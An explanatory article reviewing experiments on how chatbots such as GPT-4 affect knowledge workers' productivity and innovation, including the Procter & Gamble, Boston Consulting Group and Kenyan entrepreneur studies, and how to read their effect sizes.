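# The effects of chatbots on innovation by knowledge workers

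## What do studies of chatbots and innovation measure?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Since 2022, economists and management scholars have run experiments to study how using these chatbots affects professionals' work.

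Most of these professionals are knowledge workers, people whose job is mainly to create, apply or combine specialised knowledge, such as consultants, engineers and marketers. In *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (1999), the management writer Peter Drucker credited twentieth-century management with a fifty-fold rise in the productivity of manual workers in manufacturing, and thought its next task was to make knowledge workers more productive. Knowledge workers' productivity is harder to measure because their output is harder to count than factory parts. A marketer may produce one good idea in an afternoon, or none.

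Innovation here means generating new and useful ideas, screening them (comparing the candidates and keeping a few) and developing the ones kept. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2024 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, followed this sequence. Each participant or pair, some of them with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote five ideas for a real business problem, picked one and developed it into a proposal. A chatbot may help at one step but have no effect or do harm at another, and a score for the finished proposal alone would not show that.

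### Kinds of study

Randomised laboratory experiments give the firmest evidence of cause and effect. Researchers recruit participants, often students or members of an online panel, randomly choose who may use a chatbot, and give everyone the same task. With enough participants, randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If the chatbot group then does better by more than luck would explain, the chatbot caused the difference. The weakness of these experiments is that they are artificial. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, which reports a laboratory experiment on brainstorming from long before ChatGPT, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) conceded that their students had too little time, too few resources and too little prior contact with the problem to match a real situation fully.

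A field experiment also uses random assignment, but its participants are real employees doing their job or tasks modelled on it. Besides the Procter & Gamble study, the best-known example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. Such participants know the work and have something at stake, as the consultants' results could affect their annual bonuses. In exchange, researchers give up some control. At Procter & Gamble, when one member of a pair failed to turn up, the researchers moved the other to the group that worked alone. A field experiment can also differ from ordinary working life. The Procter & Gamble experiment was a one-day online workshop among people who mostly did not know each other, so it cannot show whether a gain lasts, what happens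 to skills over a year, or whether any of the products sell.

Researchers often cannot randomise who uses a chatbot, because a firm buys licences for everybody or staff simply start using one. They can instead compare how results changed for adopters and non-adopters over the same period. Suppose that adopting firms went from 10 patents a year to 13, and the others from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is 2 extra patents a year. This estimate is right only if the adopters would also have gained 1 without chatbots, which nobody can observe. There is good reason to doubt this, because people who choose a new tool differ from people who do not. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite evidence that early users of generative AI are disproportionately male and more confident with technology. Likewise, a firm that was already growing may be the first to buy licences. The advantage of these comparisons is that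 they can follow whole firms for years and count patents or product launches.

Surveys can establish how many engineers use a chatbot, what they use it for, and whether they like it. They are much less reliable for finding out whether the chatbot has caused their work to improve. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, participants with GPT-4 handed in better proposals on average than people who worked alone without it, yet they were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth.

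Whatever a study's design, its effect sizes describe one model at one date and can become outdated. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The working paper appeared that September and the journal article in March 2026, when the model was three years old. *The Cybernetic Teammate* presents its numbers as indicating the direction of an effect, not as estimates that will hold for later models.

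### How researchers score ideas

Studies usually have experts in the field rate each idea, typically from 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote it or whether a chatbot helped. In the Procter & Gamble study, judges scored overall quality, novelty and feasibility. Each proposal received more than three independent ratings on average, because a single judge's rating is unreliable.

An innovation has to be both new and useful, but separate scores for the two do not always measure separate things. Girotra and colleagues asked two graduate students to score product ideas on novelty, technical feasibility, demand and two other criteria. The scores were so closely correlated that the researchers found only one underlying factor. Good ideas may be good in every respect, or the judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it in all five scores. When potential customers were the judges, however,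 *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how novel an idea seemed and how willing people were to buy it (a correlation of −0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

Their main measure was purchase intent. They compared 200 product ideas that MBA students had written in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 produced in May 2023, all for goods that college students could buy for 50 dollars or less. Americans of college age rated the ideas on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers gave these answers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged about 20 answers per idea. The average is not the percentage of respondents who would buy the product, since an idea scores 50% if every respondent answers "might or might not". Purchase intent reflects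 the views of potential customers, but they see only a paragraph about the product, and for an internal process or a research method there may be no customer to ask.

When experts or customers rate ideas one at a time, their ratings don't show how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. To measure this, researchers use software that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning close together. The usual measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions in which two embeddings point. It is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 for unrelated texts. A set's idea diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs. In one example from Terwiesch and colleagues, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are close together, and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack is far from both.

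Most of the gap in diversity between GPT-4's ideas and the students' concerned their content rather than their wording. The researchers had a language model reword all 400 ideas to check whether the index was mainly responding to the similar style in which a chatbot writes everything. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained.

### Reading an effect in standard deviations

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of scores lie within one SD of the average. To convert a raw gain to SDs, researchers divide it by the SD of the control group, the people who worked without the chatbot.

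At Procter & Gamble, individuals with GPT-4 scored 0.37 SD higher than individuals without it, or about 9.6% on the raw scale. If the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, the average proposal from the GPT-4 group would score higher than about 64% of the proposals from the control group. Because the two groups' scores overlap a lot, a randomly chosen GPT-4 proposal would beat a randomly chosen control proposal about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference.

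Percentages and SDs both depend on how the work is scored. In the consulting experiment, human graders gave the control group an average of 4.4 points out of 10, and gave consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use 1.5 points more, a gain of 34%. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it gave the control group 7.1 points and the trained group 1.3 points more. The gain in points was nearly the same, but it was only 19% because the control group's score was higher.

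The human graders' gain is more than 3 SDs, several times the Procter & Gamble figure, but this doesn't mean the chatbot is several times as useful to consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues averaged each person's grades over as many as 18 answers, which cancels much of the luck in any single grade and so shrinks the SD by which the gain is divided. At Procter & Gamble, each participant or pair handed in a single proposal. Effects in SDs are only roughly comparable unless the studies built their scores in similar ways.

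### Why the best idea counts

An average may be the wrong measure, whatever its unit, because a firm that needs a new product develops only a few of its ideas. Girotra and colleagues argue that the firm would therefore rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 that are merely good. The firm loses little on a bad idea once somebody has recognised it as bad. Manufacturers have the opposite preference, because a factory that makes one superb unit and scraps 99 goes bankrupt.

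Their model treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality, and the spread of their quality. The number matters because the best idea falls short of a given level only if every idea does. If each idea independently has a 5% chance of reaching some high level, the chance that at least one of five ideas reaches it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 20 ideas, the chance is 64%.

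For normally distributed quality, the expected best of *n* independent ideas is the mean plus the SD times a factor that depends only on *n*. That factor is about 1.16 for 5 ideas, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Let people without a chatbot produce ideas with mean 0 and SD 1, and let a chatbot raise the mean to 0.37, a figure borrowed from the Procter & Gamble result:

| Number of ideas | Mean quality | SD of quality | Expected quality of the best idea |
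|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 1.30 |

Quadrupling the number of ideas from 5 to 20 adds about 0.7 to the quality of the best idea, and a further fivefold increase to 100 adds slightly less than that. In the last row, the chatbot improves the average idea but halves the spread, and the best idea is clearly worse than the best of 20 without a chatbot. The halving is an assumption for illustration, but with 20 ideas, a fall of about a fifth in the SD would be enough to cancel the benefit of the higher mean. A firm could make up for the narrower spread by generating more ideas, since a chatbot produces them almost free of charge. It would need more than 400 to get back to 1.87, and somebody would then have to find the best one.

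Recognizing the best idea is a separate skill, which Girotra and colleagues add to the model as a fourth factor. Their experiment, with 44 students in groups of four, compared teams that worked together for 30 minutes with groups whose members first spent 10 minutes alone. The groups that began alone produced an average of 28 ideas, while the teams produced 12. Their average idea was about a quarter of a point better on a ten-point scale of business value, and their five best ideas were 0.85 points better. When the groups chose their own top five, that advantage disappeared. The correlation between the groups' rankings of their ideas and the judges' ratings was below 0.2.

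Such weak judgement changes the result of the worked example. If a group's opinion of its ideas correlates at 0.2 with their true quality, and both follow a bell curve, the idea it picks from 20 is on average 0.37 above the mean, a fifth of the 1.87 it would reach with perfect judgement. With equally poor judgement, it would pick an idea of about 0.56 from the chatbot's narrower set. The chatbot therefore helps people who choose almost blindly, because it raises the average, but hurts people who can recognise the best ideas, because it narrows the spread.

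The diversity of a set of ideas is different from the spread in their quality, though the two are easily confused. Twenty designs for a desk organiser, for example, have little diversity even if they range from useless to brilliant. In the comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues, the quality scores of GPT-4's ideas and the students' ideas had similar SDs, but GPT-4's ideas were less diverse. The average similarity between ideas was 0.41 for GPT-4 when it worked without examples, compared with 0.22 for the students.

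Similar ideas plausibly vary less in quality, since ideas that meet the same need in the same way should be about equally good. Girotra and colleagues tested this by scoring how much each idea resembled the one before. When ideas were more similar, purchase intent varied less, as expected, but business value varied just as much. A set of similar ideas may therefore still contain an excellent one. But if all the ideas address the same need and that need turns out not to exist, they will all fail.

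## How much do professionals gain from a chatbot, and who gains most?

Two early studies are still the benchmarks for what professionals gain from a large language model, though the models they tested are long out of date. They found large gains in speed and the biggest improvements among the weakest workers. Researchers have since argued about how far the second finding holds.

### Two early benchmarks

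*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment with 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. It ran in January and February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Each person was given two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar effort on signing up. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to ChatGPT, and participants earned more money for higher grades.

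The control group took 27 minutes on average to complete the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 0.45 SD (18%) higher. Graders gave its work higher marks for originality as well as for writing and content. These figures compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the chatbot. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used it, as did 10% to 20% of the control group. The grade gain for people who used it only because of the experiment was therefore larger, at roughly 0.7 SD.

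Noy and Zhang measured each participant's skill by the grade on the first task, which came before the ChatGPT group signed up for the tool. In the control group, grades on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41, so people who did well once tended to do well again. In the ChatGPT group the correlation was only 0.14. Participants in that group with low first grades gained one to two points, while those with high first grades stayed at the same level, and both saved about ten minutes. Some low scorers had been unlucky on the first task and would have improved anyway, but that was equally true in the control group, so luck cannot explain the difference between the groups.

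*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents over many months. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what was wrong. The tool was an assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. It was not quite a chatbot, because it monitored the chat between customer and agent and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

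The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and only as fast as two trainers could teach people to use it. Agents on the same team therefore got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not. However, managers chose who went first, and the agents who got access had already been solving more problems per hour than those who never did (2.0 against 1.7). The researchers estimated a gain of 24% when they adjusted only for date and location. When they compared each agent with their own earlier record and adjusted for growing experience, the estimate fell to 15%, or 0.3 more solved problems per hour.

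Most of this gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. The most skilled agents also solved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

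### What the model passes on

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the developer trained the assistant. The developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on past support chats, labelled by how well each had gone, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. Good agents have habits they may never have put into words, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. A model can learn these habits from examples and suggest replies to beginners that reflect them. The best agents gain little because the assistant suggests methods they already use.

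Two further findings fit this explanation. After the chatbot was introduced, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. The fifth of agents who followed its suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, against 10% for the fifth who followed them least closely. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the agents rather than the effect of the advice.

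If the model spreads the best workers' methods, people still have to invent new ones. Over time the best agents followed the suggestions more often, although the quality of their chats had slipped a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the company will collect fewer original answers from these agents, making later versions of the assistant worse at new problems. They found no such decline during the study.

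The gap between weak and strong writers narrowed among Noy and Zhang's professionals because most of those who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. A third of the ChatGPT group handed in the chatbot's first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but most of them spent two minutes or less doing so after pasting it in. Time spent editing had no relation to the grade, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw ChatGPT answers that Noy and Zhang had mixed in for the same graders.

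That could happen only because the tasks suited the chatbot. They could be described in a short prompt and required neither knowledge of a particular company nor precise facts. Real jobs are often different. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. About a third of the non-users said ChatGPT was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

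### How typical the gains are

Later research has found broadly similar gains, but they vary widely between settings. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence up to September 2025, found productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, on which novices tended to gain most. The evidence on complex tasks was mixed.

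*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 estimates of how much faster or better programmers work with generative AI than without it. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, but the true effects seem to vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a bell curve, the tools would make programmers less productive in about one in four settings. The average is therefore a rather poor guide to what a particular firm will gain.

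A more recent model has also narrowed gaps in performance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. The participants' schooling varied widely, whereas firms tend to hire similar people for a given job. Each participant had to analyse several sources of information and reply to an email from an imaginary boss, diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People with more education scored 0.55 SD higher than people with less when neither group had the assistant, and 0.14 SD higher when both did. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.24 SD and those of the more educated by 0.83 SD. Some of the gap remained, partly because the more educated participants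 wrote more detailed prompts.

### Where strong performers gained more

Owners of small businesses in Kenya had the opposite experience. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which a random half of 640 owners got free access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The owners ran fast-food joints, poultry farms, internet cafés and the like, and half had been in business for about a year or less. The control group received a written business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers asked all the owners about revenue and profits four times over the next two months.

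On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to analyze owners separately by whether their businesses had done better or worse than the median before the experiment. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the adviser had no effect on strong performers, a difference as large as theirs would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

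Otis and colleagues searched the messages for the reason. Weak and strong performers sent similar numbers of questions on similar topics. A program trained to predict from the questions whether an owner was a weak or strong performer was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The adviser's answers to the two groups were just as similar. It gave three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner received about two dozen.

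The owners differed in which suggestions they put into practice. In the surveys, 39% of weak performers in the control group mentioned recent price cuts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Both cost money immediately and pay off only if they bring in enough new customers. Strong performers with the adviser described more specific changes. One found another source of power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This analysis came after the main result and relies on the owners' short descriptions of their changes, so it offers a plausible explanation rather than a tested one.

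Who gains may also depend on skill with the chatbot. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The rest could use textbooks, videos, fellow students or anything else except a language model. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group earned 56% of the points and the others 48%, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

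"AI Interaction Competence" predicted which students gained more from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the answers, and refine them in further exchanges. Beginners who had this skill gained the most, and beginners without it gained much less.

The study has weaknesses that matter for this finding. Twenty students in the comparison group dropped out before the exam, against nine in the ChatGPT group. The comparison group's average is too high if mostly unprepared students left, or too low if mostly busy and able ones did. Anand and Idan also list their key measure among the students' self-assessments in one place but say elsewhere that they inferred it from behaviour. With 179 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of grades or prior knowledge.

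### Why a chatbot narrows some gaps and widens others

Some of the disagreement comes from the way researchers divide people into weak and strong:

| Study | How the researchers ranked people | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Grade on an earlier writing task | Narrowed |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Earlier speed, share of problems solved, customer satisfaction | Narrowed |
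| Cruces and colleagues | Schooling | Narrowed |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier revenue and profits | Widened |
| Anand and Idan | Grades and prior knowledge | No significant change |
| Anand and Idan | Skill with the chatbot | Widened |

A person can rank low on one of these measures and high on another. For example, a poor writer who is good at questioning a chatbot would count as a weak performer who catches up in one study and as a strong performer who pulls ahead in the other.

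The tasks also differ, mainly in how much judgement they leave to the user. If two colleagues would earn grades of 3 and 5 on their own, and both hand in a chatbot's text that earns a 5, the gap between them disappears and the better writer only saves time. Something similar happened among the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study, and weaker consultants also gained most from GPT-4 on tasks that it did well.

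When a chatbot instead offers many suggestions of mixed value, the same suggestions can help one user and harm another, depending on which one each picks. The calculation for picking the best of several ideas applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a business owner receives 24 suggestions, and that following one changes profits by −2% on average, with an SD of 5 percentage points. An owner who picks at random loses 2% on average. If an owner's ratings of the suggestions correlate at 0.5 with their true value, an owner who picks the top-rated one gains almost 3% on average, because the best of 24 draws lies about 1.95 SDs above the mean and this owner captures half of that distance. An owner whose ratings correlate below about 0.2 would do better to ignore the advice.

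Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, define the "judgement burden" as the expertise and effort a user needs to separate good output from bad. The burden depends on how much output quality varies and on who has to do the checking. It is heavier for weaker users, who have less of the subject knowledge, time and confidence that checking takes. Where the output is reliably good, or somebody else has already checked it, weaker users should gain most.

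Customer support only partly fits this account. The agents had to judge the suggestions themselves, and on average they followed 38% of them. But the developer had trained the assistant on chats that went well, and it made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. Agents also saw within minutes how a customer responded. The Kenyan owners had no such filter, and it could take them weeks to find out that a price cut had failed.

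Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For half of the course in 2024/25, a tutor checked podcasts, questions and study guides that a lecturer had generated from uploaded documents with Google's NotebookLM. Exam marks for that half rose by 2.3 out of 50 relative to the other half and the previous year, and about three quarters of the gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. This is consistent with a judgement burden but doesn't establish one. No group received the same material unchecked, and Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that extra study material could help weak students whether or not a tutor had checked it.

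The Kenyan experiment is probably the better guide to innovation, because an employee who asks a chatbot for twenty product ideas has to choose among suggestions of mixed value. The employee may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

### Creativity on the job

In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a week of ordinary work at a technology consulting firm in China, whereas most experiments on chatbots and creativity give participants a single task. They invited all 286 eligible employees below management level, and 250 took part. On 7 August 2023 they gave a random half of the participants ChatGPT accounts and examples of how to use them. The researchers do not state which version of ChatGPT they provided. Usage logs show an average of 34 uses per person, and nobody in the control group reported using ChatGPT.

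After about a week, the employees' supervisors, who did not know about the experiment, rated how creative each person had been from 1 to 5. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 and the others 3.05, a difference of 1.25 SD. All employees also wrote a short answer to a question about how to protect staff privacy when companies use digital devices, and two outside raters scored the answers. The gains here were much smaller, 0.35 SD for novelty and 0.33 SD for usefulness. When the researchers controlled for job characteristics, past performance and attitudes, the effect on novelty was only just significant and the effect on usefulness was no longer significant.

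The gap between 1.25 and about 0.35 SD is large. Supervisors saw a whole week of work, in which a chatbot could help in many ways, while the outside raters saw one answer to one question. Supervisors' ratings were also general impressions, so they may have given people credit for creativity when they had only got more done. Nobody rated the ideas that employees produced for clients, and one week is too short to show whether any of those ideas were worth developing.

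Sun and colleagues propose that ChatGPT makes people more creative by increasing their "cognitive job resources". These resources, which help people handle the mental demands of a job, are access to useful information and knowledge, and enough freedom to switch between hard and easy tasks or take a mental break. A chatbot could supply the information directly and free up time by taking over routine work. Employees with ChatGPT reported more of these resources, 4.15 against 3.38 on a five-point scale, and employees with more resources received higher creativity ratings.

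The researchers also expected the benefit to depend on "metacognitive strategies", the habit of planning an approach, monitoring whether it is working and revising it if it isn't. Somebody who notices what information is missing can ask the chatbot for it. The employees rated themselves on statements such as "I kept track of how effective my approach was". ChatGPT raised cognitive job resources by 1.01 points among employees one standard deviation above the average on this scale, and by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, among those one standard deviation below.

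Sun and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect on creativity through resources by multiplying each gain in resources by 0.23, the number of points on the supervisors' creativity scale associated with one point of resources. The effect was 0.23 points for employees with strong metacognitive strategies and 0.06 points for those with weak ones. For novelty the effects were 0.16 and 0.04, and for usefulness 0.22 and 0.06. All the effects were statistically significant for employees with strong strategies, and none were for those with weak ones.

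MIT Sloan's press release *Does generative AI actually enhance creativity in the workplace?* (2025) turned this into a stronger claim, that supervisors and outside raters found employees with ChatGPT more creative only if they had strong metacognitive strategies. The article's results do not support this for the supervisors. Only a small part of ChatGPT's effect on supervisors' ratings came through resources, and the rest did not grow with metacognitive strategies and, if anything, shrank slightly. Adding the two parts gives a gain of about 0.85 points for employees with strong and weak strategies alike.

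The outside raters' novelty scores fit the press release better. The same calculation gives a gain from ChatGPT of just over half a point for employees with strong metacognitive strategies and none for those with weak ones. But after controlling for the researchers' other variables, novelty hardly varied with metacognitive strategies in the ChatGPT group. The difference in gains comes from the control group, where employees who reported more planning and monitoring wrote less novel answers than comparable colleagues. The theory doesn't explain this, and it could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

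### What a measured trait can prove

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. Metacognitive strategies would be one if they made ChatGPT more useful. Sun and colleagues randomised access to ChatGPT, but they measured employees' metacognitive strategies rather than randomising them. If they had measured these strategies before the experiment, they could have said with some confidence that ChatGPT helped one kind of employee more than another, which would help a manager with a limited number of licences decide who should get them.

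Managers who want to train their staff need to know whether better metacognitive strategies would make ChatGPT more useful to the same people. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, shows that the usual statistical tests do not answer this reliably unless researchers have randomised the moderator, which here is the use of metacognitive strategies. People who plan and monitor their work may also be more experienced, more motivated or in jobs where a chatbot is more useful. If one of these differences explains their larger gain, training people to plan and monitor will not increase what they gain from ChatGPT. Researchers can adjust for such differences, as Sun and colleagues did for several, but only if they have measured them.

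The timing of the survey is also a problem, because the employees described both their metacognitive strategies and their job resources at the end of the week, after half of them had been using ChatGPT. A week of successful work with a chatbot could lead people to rate their own planning more highly. Average scores were similar in the two groups, so a large shift is unlikely, but ChatGPT may still have changed which employees scored high.

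To test whether metacognitive training increases ChatGPT's effect on creativity, an experiment could randomly assign employees to receive training, ChatGPT, both or neither. If ChatGPT raised creativity by 0.2 SD among untrained employees and 0.5 SD among trained ones, the training would have added 0.3 SD to ChatGPT's effect. This is feasible, since Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a two-and-a-half-hour training session improved metacognitive skills.

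The Kenyan study has the same limit, because an owner with higher profits may have more capital or a better location as well as better judgement. Anand and Idan did randomise something close to a remedy, by giving some of the beginners who studied with ChatGPT a one-off list of the essential topics and the order in which to learn them. These beginners scored 45% in the exam, against 38% for those with ChatGPT alone, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 points instead of 22. The list seemed to help students more if they had little skill in using the chatbot. Neither result reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Beginners told to study for an extra hour a day did no better.

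## Why did the same chatbot help consultants on one task and mislead them on another?

How much a chatbot helps depends on the task as well as the user. The best-known evidence comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two kinds of consulting work in May and June 2023. Consultants who used it to develop a new product did much better than those who worked without it. On a business case analysis, consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner than those without it but were wrong more often.

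### How the experiment worked

BCG's chief executive emailed the firm's consultants below management level, encouraging them to take part. Of the 852 who signed up, 758 did the experiment, about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. They were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. Each set aside five hours.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to the new product task and 373 others to the business case. Everyone first did a similar task without a chatbot, so the researchers could measure their ability. Then about a third of the people on each task worked without one again. Another third could use GPT-4 on a company website that worked like ChatGPT and recorded every exchange. The rest had the same website and an overview of about 30 minutes on how to write prompts, with a worked example and some practice. Using GPT-4 was optional, but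 97.6% of those with access used it at least once.

The consultants had good reason to try hard. Those who made an honest effort received a credit towards their annual bonus, except the lowest-scoring 5%, and supervisors learned who scored in the top 20%. Working faster brought no reward, because BCG judges work on its quality as long as it arrives on time.

| | No chatbot | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
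|---|---|---|---|
| **New product** | | | |
| Quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Share with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### Inventing a shoe

In the first task, consultants worked for an imaginary footwear company and had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. They had to think of at least ten shoes for a sport or market that other firms neglected, pick the best, describe a prototype and plan the launch. Later, they had to identify customer groups and write slogans, a press release and a memo to inspire employees. An executive at a leading footwear company confirmed that the questions covered its whole process from idea to launch.

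MBA students graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 30% higher than those without it, or 34% higher if they also had the overview. The overview's extra benefit was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Both GPT-4 groups also answered more questions and reached the last one 19 to 23 minutes sooner.

Most of the 18 answers were plans, analyses and marketing texts, and consultants did most of their inventing in the first. To check their result, Dell'Acqua and colleagues split each consultant's first answer into single ideas and had five students of product or industrial design, all with footwear experience, rate each idea's creativity. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 12% higher than the control group's, and ideas from those who also had the overview scored 14% higher. These gains are less than half the size of the main ones.

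When three of the same design students graded all 18 answers, they found gains of 36% and 39%. The difference between the larger and smaller gains must therefore come mostly from what was graded, rather than from design students being harder to impress than MBA students. GPT-4 improved a full set of plans, memos and marketing copy much more than it improved the originality of a single idea. The larger figures are more relevant to a firm that wants help turning an idea into a launch plan, and the smaller ones to a firm that wants better ideas. But the smaller figures describe the average idea, while a firm would develop only its best ones.

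Weaker consultants seem to have gained the most, though the evidence is shakier than it looks. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports gains of 31% for consultants who had ranked in the lower half on the first task and 11% for those in the upper half. *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023), an earlier article from BCG, the consultants' employer, reported 43% for weaker consultants and 17% for the strongest.

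The published comparison of the two halves follows only consultants who had GPT-4, from their first task to their second. Unlike Noy and Zhang's, it leaves out the control group, so some of the lower half may just have been unlucky on the first task. Luck probably mattered at BCG too, because across the three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored, on average, only about 0.17 points higher on the second.

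BCG also reported that GPT-4 greatly reduced the variation in performance, but it based this on grades that GPT-4 itself had given. Grades given by humans did not vary less among consultants who used GPT-4. Their standard deviation was 0.45 points among consultants without a chatbot, 0.61 among those with GPT-4 and 0.52 among those who also had the overview. The general gain in performance is much more certain than the reduction in variation. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 scored higher than a randomly chosen consultant without it about 93% of the time.

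On the shoe task, consultants who left GPT-4's text alone did best. According to BCG, each additional 10% difference between GPT-4's draft and the final answer was associated with a fall of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is only a correlation, since consultants chose how much to edit, and those with poor drafts may have edited more. But the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study also gained nothing measurable from editing.

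### Choosing a brand

The second task concerned Kleding, an imaginary clothing company with one brand for men, one for women and one for children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret it. As an invented example, the figures might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager mentions in passing that most of that growth came from a one-off order.

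Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with BCG to design a case that GPT-4 would get wrong if a consultant only pasted in the instructions and documents. A consultant could still find the right brand by reading the interviews carefully or by guiding GPT-4 through the problem.

Without a chatbot, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the overview. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in their abstract that consultants using AI were "19% less likely" to be correct, but they mean 19 percentage points, the drop from 84% to the 65% average of the two GPT-4 groups. The relative drop is 23%, the figure BCG published.

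Time pressure cannot explain the mistakes. The consultants all had an hour for the case and no bonus depended on speed, but those with GPT-4 spent 31 minutes on it and those with the overview spent 26.

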